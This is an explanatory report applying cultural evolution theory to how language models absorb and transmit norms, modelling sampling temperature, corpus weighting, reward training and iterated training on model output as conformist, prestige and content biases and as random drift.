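# What cultural evolution theory predicts about how language models absorb and pass on norms

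## Cultural transmission and the training of language models

Cultural evolution theory treats culture as something that evolves. Culture here means anything people learn from one another rather than inherit genetically, including languages, techniques, beliefs and customs. The theory's mathematical founders, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman in 1981 and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson in 1985, borrowed the tools of population genetics and replaced reproduction with social learning. A typical question is which customs will be common in ten generations, and which will have vanished, if people learn from each other by a given rule.

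A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by making such predictions one after another. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of the text these programs learned from. Many people now ask the programs for advice, and some of what the programs write ends up on the web, where later programs learn from it. Language models therefore have roughly the same role that parents, teachers and books have in cultural evolution theory. They take in norms, which are shared standards of what people do or ought to do, and pass them on.

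### Small rules, large consequences

Suppose that 70% of the people who write about visiting hold that a guest should take off their shoes at the door, and that the other 30% hold that a guest should keep them on. Each of the two norms is a variant, one of several competing forms of the same cultural trait. A person or text that a learner copies from is a demonstrator. (The literature often says "model", which invites confusion once language models enter.)

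In unbiased copying, each newcomer picks one of these writers at random and adopts that writer's norm. The probability of adopting a variant therefore equals its current frequency, and the 70/30 split persists from one generation to the next, apart from chance changes. These changes are called random drift, and they matter mostly in small groups. In the simulations of a textbook chapter, *Chapter 1 Unbiased transmission*, a population of 100 sometimes loses one of its two variants within 200 generations, while a population of 10,000 rarely does.

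Suppose each newcomer instead looks at three writers and adopts whichever norm at least two of them hold. A newcomer's chance of adopting the shoes-off norm rises only from 70% to about 78%. But the next generation learns from a population that is already at 78%, so the share rises to 88%, then 96%, then above 99%. After four generations the minority norm has almost disappeared, though nobody disliked it or argued against it. The theory exists because people are bad at intuiting how a rule that individuals learn by will change a whole population.

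The three-writer rule is an extreme case of conformist bias, the tendency to adopt the most common variant with a probability higher than its frequency. *Chapter 4 Biased transmission*, from the same textbook, points out that "copying the majority" is a poor name for this bias, because an unbiased learner also ends up with the majority's norm most of the time. With a 70% majority, a learner is conformist only if its probability of adopting the majority's norm exceeds 70%. The chapter also warns that averages can hide conformity. When its simulated populations start at 50/50, the average over many runs stays near one half whether or not the learners conform, yet with full conformity each run ends with everybody holding the same variant.

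Conformist bias is one form of frequency dependence, in which the chance of adopting a variant depends on how common it is. A preference for rare variants is another. Other biases do not depend on how common a variant is. *Formalising prestige bias* describes prestige bias as a tendency to copy people who are "highly respected and admired". If the etiquette columnists are all among the 30% who keep their shoes on, that norm may spread again. Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it is, regardless of who holds it. Taking shoes off may spread simply because clean floors are an easy reason to remember.

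All of these biases select among variants without changing them, but people also change what they receive. For example, someone who hears "shoes off, except at parties, and not for Grandmother" might pass on only "shoes off". If most learners simplify a norm in the same direction, their versions converge without any selection among them, a process known as cultural attraction. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger et al., 2024) distinguishes a Californian school, which explains cultural change mainly by selection through learning biases, from a Parisian school, which explains it mainly by transformation during transmission. Both explanations are relevant to language models, which select among variants and also rewrite nearly everything they pass on.

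### What people do and what people ought to do

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), following the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, distinguishes two kinds of norm that can easily differ. Descriptive norms specify what most people do, and injunctive norms specify what people ought to do or what others approve of. In print, the first kind appears as a report of a practice, such as "Most visitors here leave their shoes in the hall", and the second as a rule, such as "please take your shoes off". A single scene can teach both, as when a child watches her sister share a toy and then hears their mother praise her for it.

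People themselves draw conclusions about what should be done from what they think others do. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on Delphi, a model that learned to give moral judgements from a large bank of people's verdicts, cites the finding that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe that most others avoid it. Text records behaviour and judgements unevenly, because people seldom write about doing the ordinary thing but might write about a guest who walked mud across the carpet. The share of sentences in favour of a norm therefore can't be read as the share of people who hold it, let alone the share who follow it. Some norms are rarely written down. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit norms, which a community can state as rules,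 from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a conversation partner, which people recognise but cannot put into a standard form of words.

There is some evidence that models also blend the two kinds. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For hours of television a day, the answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the spontaneous numbers are near three whatever the question. For daily calories, the spontaneous number was 3.7, which counts as a move from the average of 2,400 towards the ideal of 2,000. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers invented a hobby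 and gave the model a hundred people's weekly hours, with a grade for each. Its spontaneous numbers shifted towards the well-graded end, while its estimates of the average stayed accurate. So a model may estimate accurately what people do and still give examples that lean towards what they ought to do.

### How a model is made and used

Developers build a training corpus by collecting web pages, books and other documents, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how heavily to weight each source. In cultural evolution terms, they choose the demonstrators and how often the learner encounters each one. A filter that keeps edited prose and drops forum posts works much like prestige bias, and it can turn a 70/30 split among writers into 85/15 or 50/50 before training begins.

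Next comes pretraining, in which the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus from those before it. In the long run, its error is smallest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 70% of passages that open with "at the door a guest should" continue with "take off their shoes", the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 70%, not 100%. In theory, then, pretraining is unbiased copying. The social-learning question at this step is whether this holds in practice, and there are reasons for doubt. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues observe in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that models reproduce text faithfully on average, and so do best in situations common in their training data and worst in rare ones. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text but does not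 yet behave like an assistant.

In post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, people write example answers and compare the model's attempts. Developers then adjust the model towards the answers people prefer, often using a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict the ratings. The norms that get selected therefore depend on whose approval counts and on what grounds they give it. Even if raters only slightly prefer the shoes-off answer, the highest-scoring behaviour is to give it every time, unless the developers deliberately keep the assistant close to its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words to do with agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favour words to do with communion, and that the pretrained models underneath already have the same leanings. The selection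 therefore also depends partly on what the reward model's own base model absorbed from its corpus.

To write, a trained model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one. A setting called temperature makes likely tokens likelier when it is below 1 and evens out the odds when it is above 1. If the choice between the two shoe norms depends on a single token, a model that has learned a 70/30 split gives 70/30 at temperature 1, about 84/16 at 0.5, and the majority's norm every time at zero. Sampling can therefore produce the pattern of conformist bias in a model that learned without that bias, so anyone who sees only the output has to consider both explanations.

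Then people read the answer. Farrell and colleagues remark that someone who asks for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers, but the user sees only one reply. Transmission at this step depends on how much weight people give that reply compared with their neighbours' judgement and their own, and on whether they treat the model as a prestigious demonstrator or as a search tool.

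Finally some of the output returns to the web and enters the corpora of later models. The fraction of a corpus that models wrote is its synthetic share, and a chain in which each learner learns from the output of the one before is iterated learning. Much depends on what people let through. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) contrasts descriptive publication, in which text goes out as it comes, with normative publication, in which somebody first applies an outside standard such as correctness or novelty. In its mathematical model the descriptive rule drives the shared corpus towards shallow patterns and the normative rule can preserve structure. (A "normative" standard of this kind need not concern manners or morals.)

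### Where the comparison comes from, and where it strains

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the most developed statement of the parallel in *Machine culture*. They define culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect their behaviour, and they argue that machines now alter all three processes by which it evolves, namely variation, transmission and selection. Their best example of new variation is the Go program AlphaGo, which estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the 37th move it made in a 2016 game. Professional play, which had barely improved since 1950, improved soon afterwards. Chatbots are mainly a case of transmission, since they learn chiefly to reproduce human output. Selection runs in both directions, with recommender systems choosing what people see and human raters choosing among a model's outputs, as a teacher picks among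 a student's attempts.

Cultural evolution theory is a useful framework, but it does not determine the direction of change. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a few dominant models could reduce cultural diversity, but also that personalised models could fragment culture by echoing each user's own views. The outcome depends on the learning rules, which researchers have to measure.

Farrell and colleagues regard the language model as a technology rather than a learner, classing it with print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have gathered. One of them, Shalizi (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process of transmission itself, as writing did. Whether the model is a learner or a technology matters less than one might expect for predicting how common each variant becomes, since a distorting channel shifts a 70/30 split in the same way as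 a biased learner. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat the model both as a mirror in which researchers can read a culture and as an engine that changes it.

The comparison between human learners and language models is imperfect. A human newcomer learns from a few dozen people, whereas a model learns from millions at once. Chance, which strongly affects which norms spread in small human groups, should therefore have little effect on a norm with 30% support, though it may still determine whether a norm that appears in only a handful of documents survives. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* lists the routes by which people learn: from parents, from other adults, and from members of their own age cohort. Pretraining involves something like learning from other adults, but a model has no cohort of peers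 who settle on their own customs by adjusting to one another.

More fundamentally, no community rewards a model for conforming during pretraining. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that a regularity is a norm only if a group maintains it. The group's members must interact, each must have a stake that they act to protect, and they must be able to affect one another's stakes. A model that recommends taking one's shoes off meets none of these conditions by itself. It reproduces a regularity whose maintenance, in the paper's words, "happened elsewhere". Raters do reward the model in post-training, but they are not fellow group members with something at stake.

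Two replies weaken this objection. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, argue that people, too, follow norms largely by completing patterns, working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one. Models in use can also receive social feedback. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) placed models in a simulation of five cultures that conveyed unstated norms through conversation and incentives, and found that models with a memory could generally absorb those norms. The objection therefore applies more strongly to treating pretraining as socialisation than to agents that remember how others reacted.

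### Four predictions

With these reservations, the theory predicts that language models will amplify majority views. If 70% of the relevant training text expresses one norm and 30% another, a model should express the majority norm more than 70% of the time, whether the excess arises in learning, post-training or sampling. The theory also predicts that models will over-weight prestigious sources, so a norm found in reference works and major newspapers should appear in their output more often than its number of mentions would warrant. Writers seldom state their standing in the text, so a model would have to infer it from the context in which a claim appears, unless the developers had already given prestigious sources more weight in the corpus.

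Rare norms should be lost first. If one writer in a thousand holds some third view about shoes, a sample of a thousand independent texts will miss that view about 37% of the time but will almost never miss the 30% norm. A later model that learns only from the sample cannot recover the missing view. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, derive the same order of loss for linguistic forms and connect it with model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety under repeated training on model output.

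The remaining prediction is that learners converge towards their own biases. Guo and colleagues take it from a proof by Griffiths and Kalish about idealised learners, who combine what they see with prior expectations by the rules of probability. When each learns from the one before in a chain, their beliefs eventually reflect those expectations and not the data the chain began with. Guo and colleagues call the link to language models a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence.

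This last prediction can contradict the one about majorities, so the two together are more informative than either alone. If the corpus instead starts at 30/70, with most writers in favour of keeping shoes on, the shoes stay on if conformity governs the chain. But if the learner's own bias governs it, the chain ends in the same place as before, whichever norm had the majority at the start.

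## Theory: copying the majority, the prestigious and the appealing

Conformity and a learner's own bias can lead a chain of learners to different outcomes, but they already work differently in a single round of learning, in which one learner takes in what others have said or done and then expresses one variant. Seeing the difference requires a formula for each bias. The formulas also predict the size of each effect, such as how much less often a model should express a norm that 30% of its training text supports when the sampling temperature is 0.7.

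### Conformity as an exponent

Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, set out a widely used formula for a population in which everyone has one of two variants, A or B. If a share x of the population has A, a newcomer adopts A with probability

P(A) = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f)

The exponent f measures conformity. At f = 1, the denominator equals 1 and P(A) equals x, which is unbiased copying. When f is above 1, the more common variant gets more than its share of newcomers. For example, at f = 2, 69% of newcomers adopt a variant held by 60% of the population. The rarer variant gets more than its share when f is below 1, a pattern called anti-conformity.

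Other rules for following the majority translate roughly into this one. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* describes Boyd and Richerson's original model, in which each learner samples three others and leans disproportionately towards the majority among them. The three-writer rule for taking off shoes is the extreme version, and it turns 70% support into 78%, as an exponent of about 1.5 would. The equivalent exponent changes slightly with a variant's support, and is 1.6 when support is 10%.

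In people, f is often close to 1. Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari*, tested a range of exponents against the names of 265 popes, who usually reuse an earlier pope's name. For recent centuries, exponents of 1.11 and 1.25 fit the record, while 1.43 and above are too conformist. In the eleventh to thirteenth centuries, popes instead favoured rare names. Blythe (2008), in *Generic modes of consensus formation in stochastic language dynamics*, compared a mathematical model of competing word forms with data on how new dialects arise, and likewise argued that speakers' departures from unbiased copying are probably small. These are only two cases, and neither concerns a moral norm.

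The power formula is also only one convention. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* (Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato, 2017) uses a linear formula, in which a learner adopts a variant with probability x + b(kx − 1), where x is the variant's share and k is the number of variants. Any variant with more than 1/k of the population gains under this rule, whereas the threshold under the power formula depends on all the shares. With four variants at 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the linear rule always helps the 30% variant, but the power rule at f = 2 leaves it at exactly 30%. Researchers studying human data have to choose between such formulas by convenience or fit, but there is less to choose for a language model because its sampling program computes the power formula.

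### From training text to output

Take a point in a text where the next token decides between A and B, and suppose that a share x of the training passages that reach this point go on with A. If the model gives A a probability q, its average prediction error there is

−x ln q − (1 − x) ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = x. So pretraining aims at f = 1.

Training only weakly penalizes small departures from q = x. With x = 0.7, the error is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.628 at q = 0.78 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. Near-certainty more than doubles the error, but the exaggeration produced by the three-writer rule raises it by less than 3%. A model with limited capacity, or one whose training stopped early, could therefore be mildly conformist or mildly anti-conformist, and training would do little to correct it. Guo and colleagues list a "frequency bias" among the effects of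 next-token training. The error formula does not itself produce a bias in the sense of an f above 1, so any bias of this kind has to come from imperfect learning or from sampling.

Sampling certainly can produce it. A language model gives each possible token a score, z. The sampling program divides the scores by the temperature T and then converts them into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(z_A/T) / (e^(z_A/T) + e^(z_B/T))

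At T = 1, a model that has learned the training frequencies gives A a probability of x, which means that e^(z_A) is proportional to x and e^(z_B) to 1 − x. Raising both to the power 1/T gives

P(A) = x^(1/T) / (x^(1/T) + (1 − x)^(1/T))

This is the conformist formula with f = 1/T. The derivation is the author's own, though both halves of it are standard. At T = 0.7 the exponent is 1.43, and the model expresses a 30% minority norm 23% of the time. Rarer norms lose proportionally more:

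| Temperature | Exponent f | 30% norm becomes | 10% norm becomes | 1% norm becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 34% | 16% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 23% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16% | 1.2% | 0.01% |

By this measure, a model at T = 0.7 is more conformist than recent popes. Blythe's "sampler" is a speaker who uses each variant as often as the community does, like a model at T = 1. A "maximiser" always picks the variant that seems most common, like a model at T = 0.

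Guo and colleagues instead treat temperature as a bottleneck that limits how much of one generation's output reaches the next. A bottleneck and an exponent both remove rare variants, but a bottleneck does so by chance and, averaged over many runs, leaves each variant's frequency unchanged. A low temperature reduces the minority's expected frequency however large the sample is. Guo and colleagues generated 50,000 passages per generation at a default temperature of 0.8, which corresponds to f = 1.25. For any norm that appears in more than a handful of those passages, the exponent should matter far more than the bottleneck.

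They also used nucleus sampling, a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, here until their total probability reaches 95%. If one variant has a probability of 97% and the other 3%, the 3% variant never appears, an effect that no finite exponent can produce.

### Where the identity breaks down

Temperature corresponds exactly to the conformist exponent only when a single token decides the variant. Suppose that 60% of the answers to a question favour taking shoes off, but they open with six different words, each starting 10% of all answers. The 40% that favour keeping shoes on all open with the same word. At T = 0.7 the model expresses the majority's norm only 45% of the time, and at T = 0.5 only 27%. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common norm. A norm that people state in a fixed formula therefore has an advantage over one that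 they put in their own words, regardless of how many people hold each norm.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes token-level temperature from global temperature, which raises the probability of a complete answer to a power. Global temperature keeps complete answers in their original order of likelihood, which token-level temperature may not do. But global temperature would not help the majority in this example either, because it also acts on strings of words, so the majority's support would still be split six ways.

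The other limit is that x is the share among continuations of a particular prompt, not the share in the whole corpus. Suppose half of all questions about shoes concern Japan, where 95% of the relevant text says to take them off, and the other half concern another place, where 45% does. The overall share is 70%. At T = 0.5, the model recommends taking shoes off 99.7% of the time for Japan and 40% of the time for the other place, and the average is still 70%. Averaging over prompts would therefore show no conformity, although the exponent is 2 in both places. Similarly, Kunst and Mesoudi point out that human conformity can preserve differences between groups whose majorities differ, even as it removes differences within each group.

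### Counting texts instead of people

For a human population x was a share of people, but for a language model it has been a share of text. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, examined what follows when learners count how often they see a behaviour and ignore how many individuals are responsible. If a share p of the population does A, and each of them does it r times as often as the others do B, then A's share of instances is

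pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p = 26% and r = 3, this comes to 51%, so a learner who counts instances sees a majority where only about a quarter of the population has the variant. In general, a learner who counts instances and one who counts individuals disagree about which variant is in the majority whenever p is between 1/(1 + r) and one half.

In pretraining, a view's influence on a language model depends on how often it is expressed in the training text. The model's error is a sum over tokens, with no limit on how much one author can contribute. Someone who posts a hundred times that guests should keep their shoes on supplies a hundred training examples, while someone who holds the opposite view but never writes about it supplies none. Each occasion on which a writer has to choose between the variants counts once, so a long essay that mentions shoes once has no more influence on this choice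 than a one-line post.

Morgan and colleagues consider it plausible that such over-representation is widespread, though they give examples rather than an estimate. In a sample of 2.7 million Twitter users, extreme political views looked more common than they were because a small core of very active users linked to more extreme sources. Reviews of medical treatments over-represent success because patients who did well tell more people. Over-representation also depends on how public a behaviour is. Students drink in company but regret it in private, so an observer sees much more of the drinking. For norms, r depends on who chooses to write, and indignant people probably write more than contented ones.

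People have some defence against this. Morgan and colleagues note evidence that humans, and perhaps chimpanzees, take into account whether several observations are independent. A hundred posts by the same person are not independent, but the training error counts them as if they were. Developers who remove duplicate documents get rid of verbatim repetition, but not repetition by a prolific author who rephrases each time.

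Over-representation and conformity also interact. In one case that Morgan and colleagues work through, r and the conformist exponent are both 1.5, and 31% of the population does A. Conformists who count individuals adopt A with a probability of 23%. Those who count instances see A 40% of the time and adopt it with a probability of 36%. A therefore becomes more common among them, even though they also see it as the minority behavior.

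### Prestige as a weight on sources

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) summarises Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige. People differ in skill, and learners defer to the most skilled in exchange for access to them. Others can see this deference, so a newcomer who cannot judge skill directly can look for the people others already defer to. On this theory, prestige is useful only as an indirect sign of success, and people should ignore it when it isn't one or when they can see success itself.

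Brand and colleagues tested how people use prestige when choosing whom to copy, in an online quiz with 269 participants who could answer each question themselves or copy someone else's answer. Prestige was the number of times others had copied a person earlier in the quiz. When that earlier copying had been based on scores, but the scores were now hidden, participants preferred to see people's prestige rather than a random identification number. When the scores were visible, they preferred the scores. When the earlier copying had been based only on the random numbers, the estimate still leaned towards prestige, but its interval was wide enough to include no preference. The experiment strongly supports the theory's prediction that people prefer direct evidence of success, but gives weaker support to its prediction that they disregard prestige unrelated to success.

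*Formalising prestige bias* distinguishes two kinds of cues that learners might rely on. First-order cues are features of the demonstrator, such as a job title, confident manner or good clothes. Second-order cues are how others treat the demonstrator, such as how many people listen to or copy them. In the paper's simulations, an agent's chance of serving as demonstrator depends on its prestige value raised to a power ξ, the strength of the bias. At ξ = 0, everyone has an equal chance. If a tenth of the population has ten times the prestige of the rest, then at ξ = 1 the demonstrator comes from that tenth 53% of the time.

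Prestige values stay fixed with first-order cues, but with second-order cues an agent's prestige grows each time somebody copies that agent, so prestige concentrates in very few agents. In a population of 100 with frequent random switching between variants, second-order prestige still produced a dominant variant, while first-order prestige did not. Another variant could abruptly replace the dominant one.

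Carried over to a training corpus, prestige becomes a weight on each source. The following form is the author's own application of these models. Let source k hold a share n_k of the tokens, let w_k be the number of times the model trains on it, and let x_k be the share of its relevant text that expresses the norm. Pretraining then aims at the weighted average

x = Σ w_k n_k x_k / Σ w_k n_k

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses similar algebra to reach a similar result for reward models. A single model trained on the combined data from several groups of raters learns a weighted combination of the groups' preferences.

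Suppose an encyclopedia holds 5% of the tokens in a corpus, and a developer includes it four times. It then makes up 20 parts in 115, or 17%. If 90% of its relevant text expresses a norm that the rest of the corpus expresses half the time, the norm's share rises modestly, from 52% to 57%. This calculation assumes that the encyclopedia discusses the subject as often per page as the other sources do. If the encyclopedia rarely mentions shoes, repeating it will barely change how common a norm about them is in the corpus.

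Weights of this kind apply to everything in a source. A developer who repeats an encyclopedia four times to improve the model's chemistry also gives four times the weight to what it says about etiquette. Human prestige bias is more selective about the subject. In a quiz experiment with 397 participants, *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) found that people overwhelmingly preferred learning who had been popular on the topic at hand to learning who had been popular across all topics. They fell back on general prestige when the alternative was prestige from an unrelated topic. Henrich and Gil-White, however, expected prestigious people to have influence beyond their field, so how far prestige carries across subjects remains an open question.

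Repeating an encyclopedia in the training data is a case of first-order prestige, since the developer fixes its weight in advance. Second-order prestige can enter a corpus without the developer's choosing it, because people quote, reprint and paraphrase respected authors, and each copy adds another instance to the training text. A model that learns only from the number of instances will then favour those authors, much as a learner that tracked deference would.

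A model can also respond to prestige cues when someone uses it. Suppose it has learned that the encyclopedia differs from the rest of the corpus, and a prompt in formal prose resembles the encyclopedia enough that the model treats the two kinds of continuation as equally likely. For that prompt, the encyclopedia's effective weight rises from 5% to 50% and the norm's share from 52% to 70%, a much larger effect than repeating the source four times. Whether this should count as a bias is unclear, because a model that continues an encyclopedia in the style of an encyclopedia is predicting correctly. The distortion arises only if a reader takes the answer as a sample of general opinion.

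### Reward as content bias

Post-training with a reward model adds a preference for some answers because of what they are. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities, π, differ from the base model's, π_ref. A large β keeps the trained model close to its base. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. Differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of each answer y, under the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1, leads to

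ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory, and says that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

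Interpreting this tilt as content bias is this report's own inference, but a small one, because the reward depends only on the answer itself, not on how common it is or who wrote it. With two variants, the effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, −0.85 at 30% and +0.85 at 70%. Reward training adds (r_A − r_B)/β to the log-odds of A. If this shift is 2, a norm that the base model expresses 30% of the time rises to 76%.

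A small majority of raters can produce a shift of 2 in log-odds. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' rewards. Slocum and colleagues show that, under this assumption, if a share p of raters prefers an answer, the trained model's probability for it is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β), where π_ref is the base model's probability. They give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β. Even at 0.1, if the base model has no preference, an answer that 80% of raters favour gets a probability of 99.9999%. At the same β, a shift of 2 needs only 55% of raters.

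Reward training therefore acts as a content bias relative to the corpus, because it can favour a norm that few texts support. It looks like extreme conformity relative to the raters, with an exponent of 10 to 100 on whatever majority they have. Slocum and colleagues argue that even the choice between two synonyms will collapse onto one of them, but this depends on β. If 52% of raters prefer one synonym and the base model uses both equally, the choice collapses at β = 0.01, where the trained model uses the preferred word 99.97% of the time, but not at β = 0.1, where it does so 69% of the time.

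These figures describe the optimum of the objective, and an actual training run may end far from it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the danger to the reward term itself, which pulls towards a single best answer. The KL penalty only opposes that pull, so the result depends on careful tuning. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with a weight α on variety and a separate weight β on staying close to the base model. The optimum is then π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α), up to a constant. The exponent on the base model's probabilities, β/α, corresponds to f. In ordinary reward training α equals β, so f = 1, and in theory the training adds no conformity towards what the base model learned.

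### Multiplying and adding

The conformist formula is also simple in log-odds, where ln(P(A)/P(B)) = f × ln(x/(1 − x)). Conformity multiplies a variant's log-odds by f, while content bias adds to them.

A minority variant has negative log-odds, and multiplying them by an f above 1 makes them more negative. Conformity can therefore never make a minority norm more common, and even anti-conformity cannot raise it above 50%. If a norm goes from 30% in the relevant text to 76% in the model's answers, no positive f can explain the change, so something must have been added to the log-odds. Sampling then multiplies the log-odds that the reward has produced, so at T = 0.7 the same norm would appear in 84% of answers.

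A norm that starts in the majority is less informative, because conformity and content bias can both amplify it. Suppose 70% of the training text favors taking shoes off and the model gives that answer 85% of the time. Conformity with an exponent of 2.05 would explain this, and so would a content bias with a shift of 0.89. Training another model on a corpus with the proportions reversed would separate the two explanations, since conformity predicts that it will answer "off" 15% of the time and content bias predicts 51%. A corpus split evenly between the two norms would also separate them, because conformity leaves an even split unchanged and content bias does not.

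With many norms, one can plot each norm's log-odds in the model's answers against its log-odds in the text. The slope estimates f, and if a norm lies off the line through the origin with that slope, an added bias has moved it. Applying this test to language models is this report's own proposal, but researchers have used a similar equation to study animal behaviour. In *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017) gave a group of wild capuchin monkeys a hard-shelled fruit that most of them had never opened. Over 75 days the monkeys tried seven main techniques on 1,441 fruits. In the statistical model, the frequency of each technique among those a monkey had seen is raised to the power f, while other cues, such as how quickly the technique worked or how old its user was, add to the log-odds. The estimate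 of f was about 0.4, so the monkeys were mildly drawn to rare techniques, and the added effect of success was strongly positive. One immigrant male introduced the technique that most often got a fruit open, and it became the most common, whereas conformity would have stopped it from spreading while it was still rare.

Log-odds also show which minorities can grow when addition and multiplication act together. In Morgan and colleagues' case, over-representation adds ln r to the log-odds, and conformity then multiplies the sum by its exponent s. They insert particular numbers to find the point at which a minority starts to gain, and report no general solution. A line of algebra in log-odds (again this report's own) gives one. When r and s are both above 1, the minority gains if its odds exceed r^(−s/(s−1)). With both at 1.5, the threshold is odds of 8 to 27, or a share of 23%, which agrees with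 their figure.

As this case shows, an added shift is not always content bias. If x is a share of people, a prolific group of writers also adds to the log-odds, and extra weight on a source that favours a norm can lift that norm from a minority to a majority. *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps* (2026) divides the forces on competing word forms into a part that depends on frequency and a part that does not, and it calls the second part a residual rather than content bias. Separating content from prestige would require attaching the same norm to different sources.

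The slope can also be misleading. Norms are often common because people find them appealing, and raters will tend to like the norms that most people like. If the raters' majority on every question is exactly as large as the corpus's, reward training at β = 0.1 adds ten times the original log-odds, giving the plot a slope of 11 without any conformity towards the corpus. Errors in measuring the corpus shares flatten the slope, which could hide a real exponent. Barrett and colleagues warn that different learning biases can produce the same behaviour, and *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* describes inferring hidden causes from visible choices as an inverse problem. This difficulty may be unavoidable with an existing model and an existing corpus. An experimenter who writes the corpus can assign the majority at random, so that the more appealing norm starts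 out as the rarer one half the time.

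## Theory: what happens when models learn from earlier models

At a temperature of 0.9, a model that learns from text expressing a minority norm 30% of the time will express it 28% of the time. If each later model learns only from the previous model's output, the norm falls to 19% after five generations and 8% after ten. A generation is one round in which a model learns from a corpus and then writes all or part of the next one. Chance, sampling and the learner's own leanings all affect such a chain, but at very different speeds, and human text limits them in different ways.

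### Random drift

Population geneticists model change by chance alone with the Wright–Fisher process, in which each generation consists of M random draws from the one before. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Søren Riis shows that a language model that learns only word frequencies and then writes the next corpus reproduces this process exactly. The same mathematics applies to norms. Suppose a corpus has M passages that each express one of the two shoe norms, and a share p of them favor keeping shoes on. On average the next corpus has the same share, but with probability (1 − p)^M it has none that favor keeping shoes on.

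For a 30% minority this probability is negligible even when M is only 100. A norm with a single passage runs the same 37% risk as the view that one writer in a thousand holds, whether the corpus has a thousand relevant passages or a billion. So what protects a norm from drift is its number of copies, Mp. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derived an approximation for later generations, in which a rare variant has vanished by generation t with probability exp(−2Mp/t). Together with the exact formula for a single generation, it gives these chances of loss:

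| Copies in the first corpus | Lost after 1 generation | Lost by generation 10 | Lost by generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | 14% |
| 1,000 | practically never | practically never | practically never |

By Riis's first theorem, chance eventually leaves only one variant in a closed chain, and each variant's probability of being the survivor equals its initial share. A norm with 30% support therefore has a 70% probability of eventually disappearing, even if it starts with 300,000 copies in a million relevant passages. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove the same result for a simple next-token model and show how slowly it happens. Diversity, the chance that two random passages express different norms, shrinks by a fraction 1/M per generation, where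 M is the number of passages. With a million passages, diversity takes about 690,000 generations to halve.

Keeping old text does little to preserve a norm. In Riis's model, part of each corpus can carry over unchanged while the language model rewrites the rest. Rewriting only a quarter of the corpus per generation, instead of all of it, slows drift by a factor of about 2.3 but does not change the probability that the norm is eventually lost, because the retained text comes from the previous corpus and may already lack the norm.

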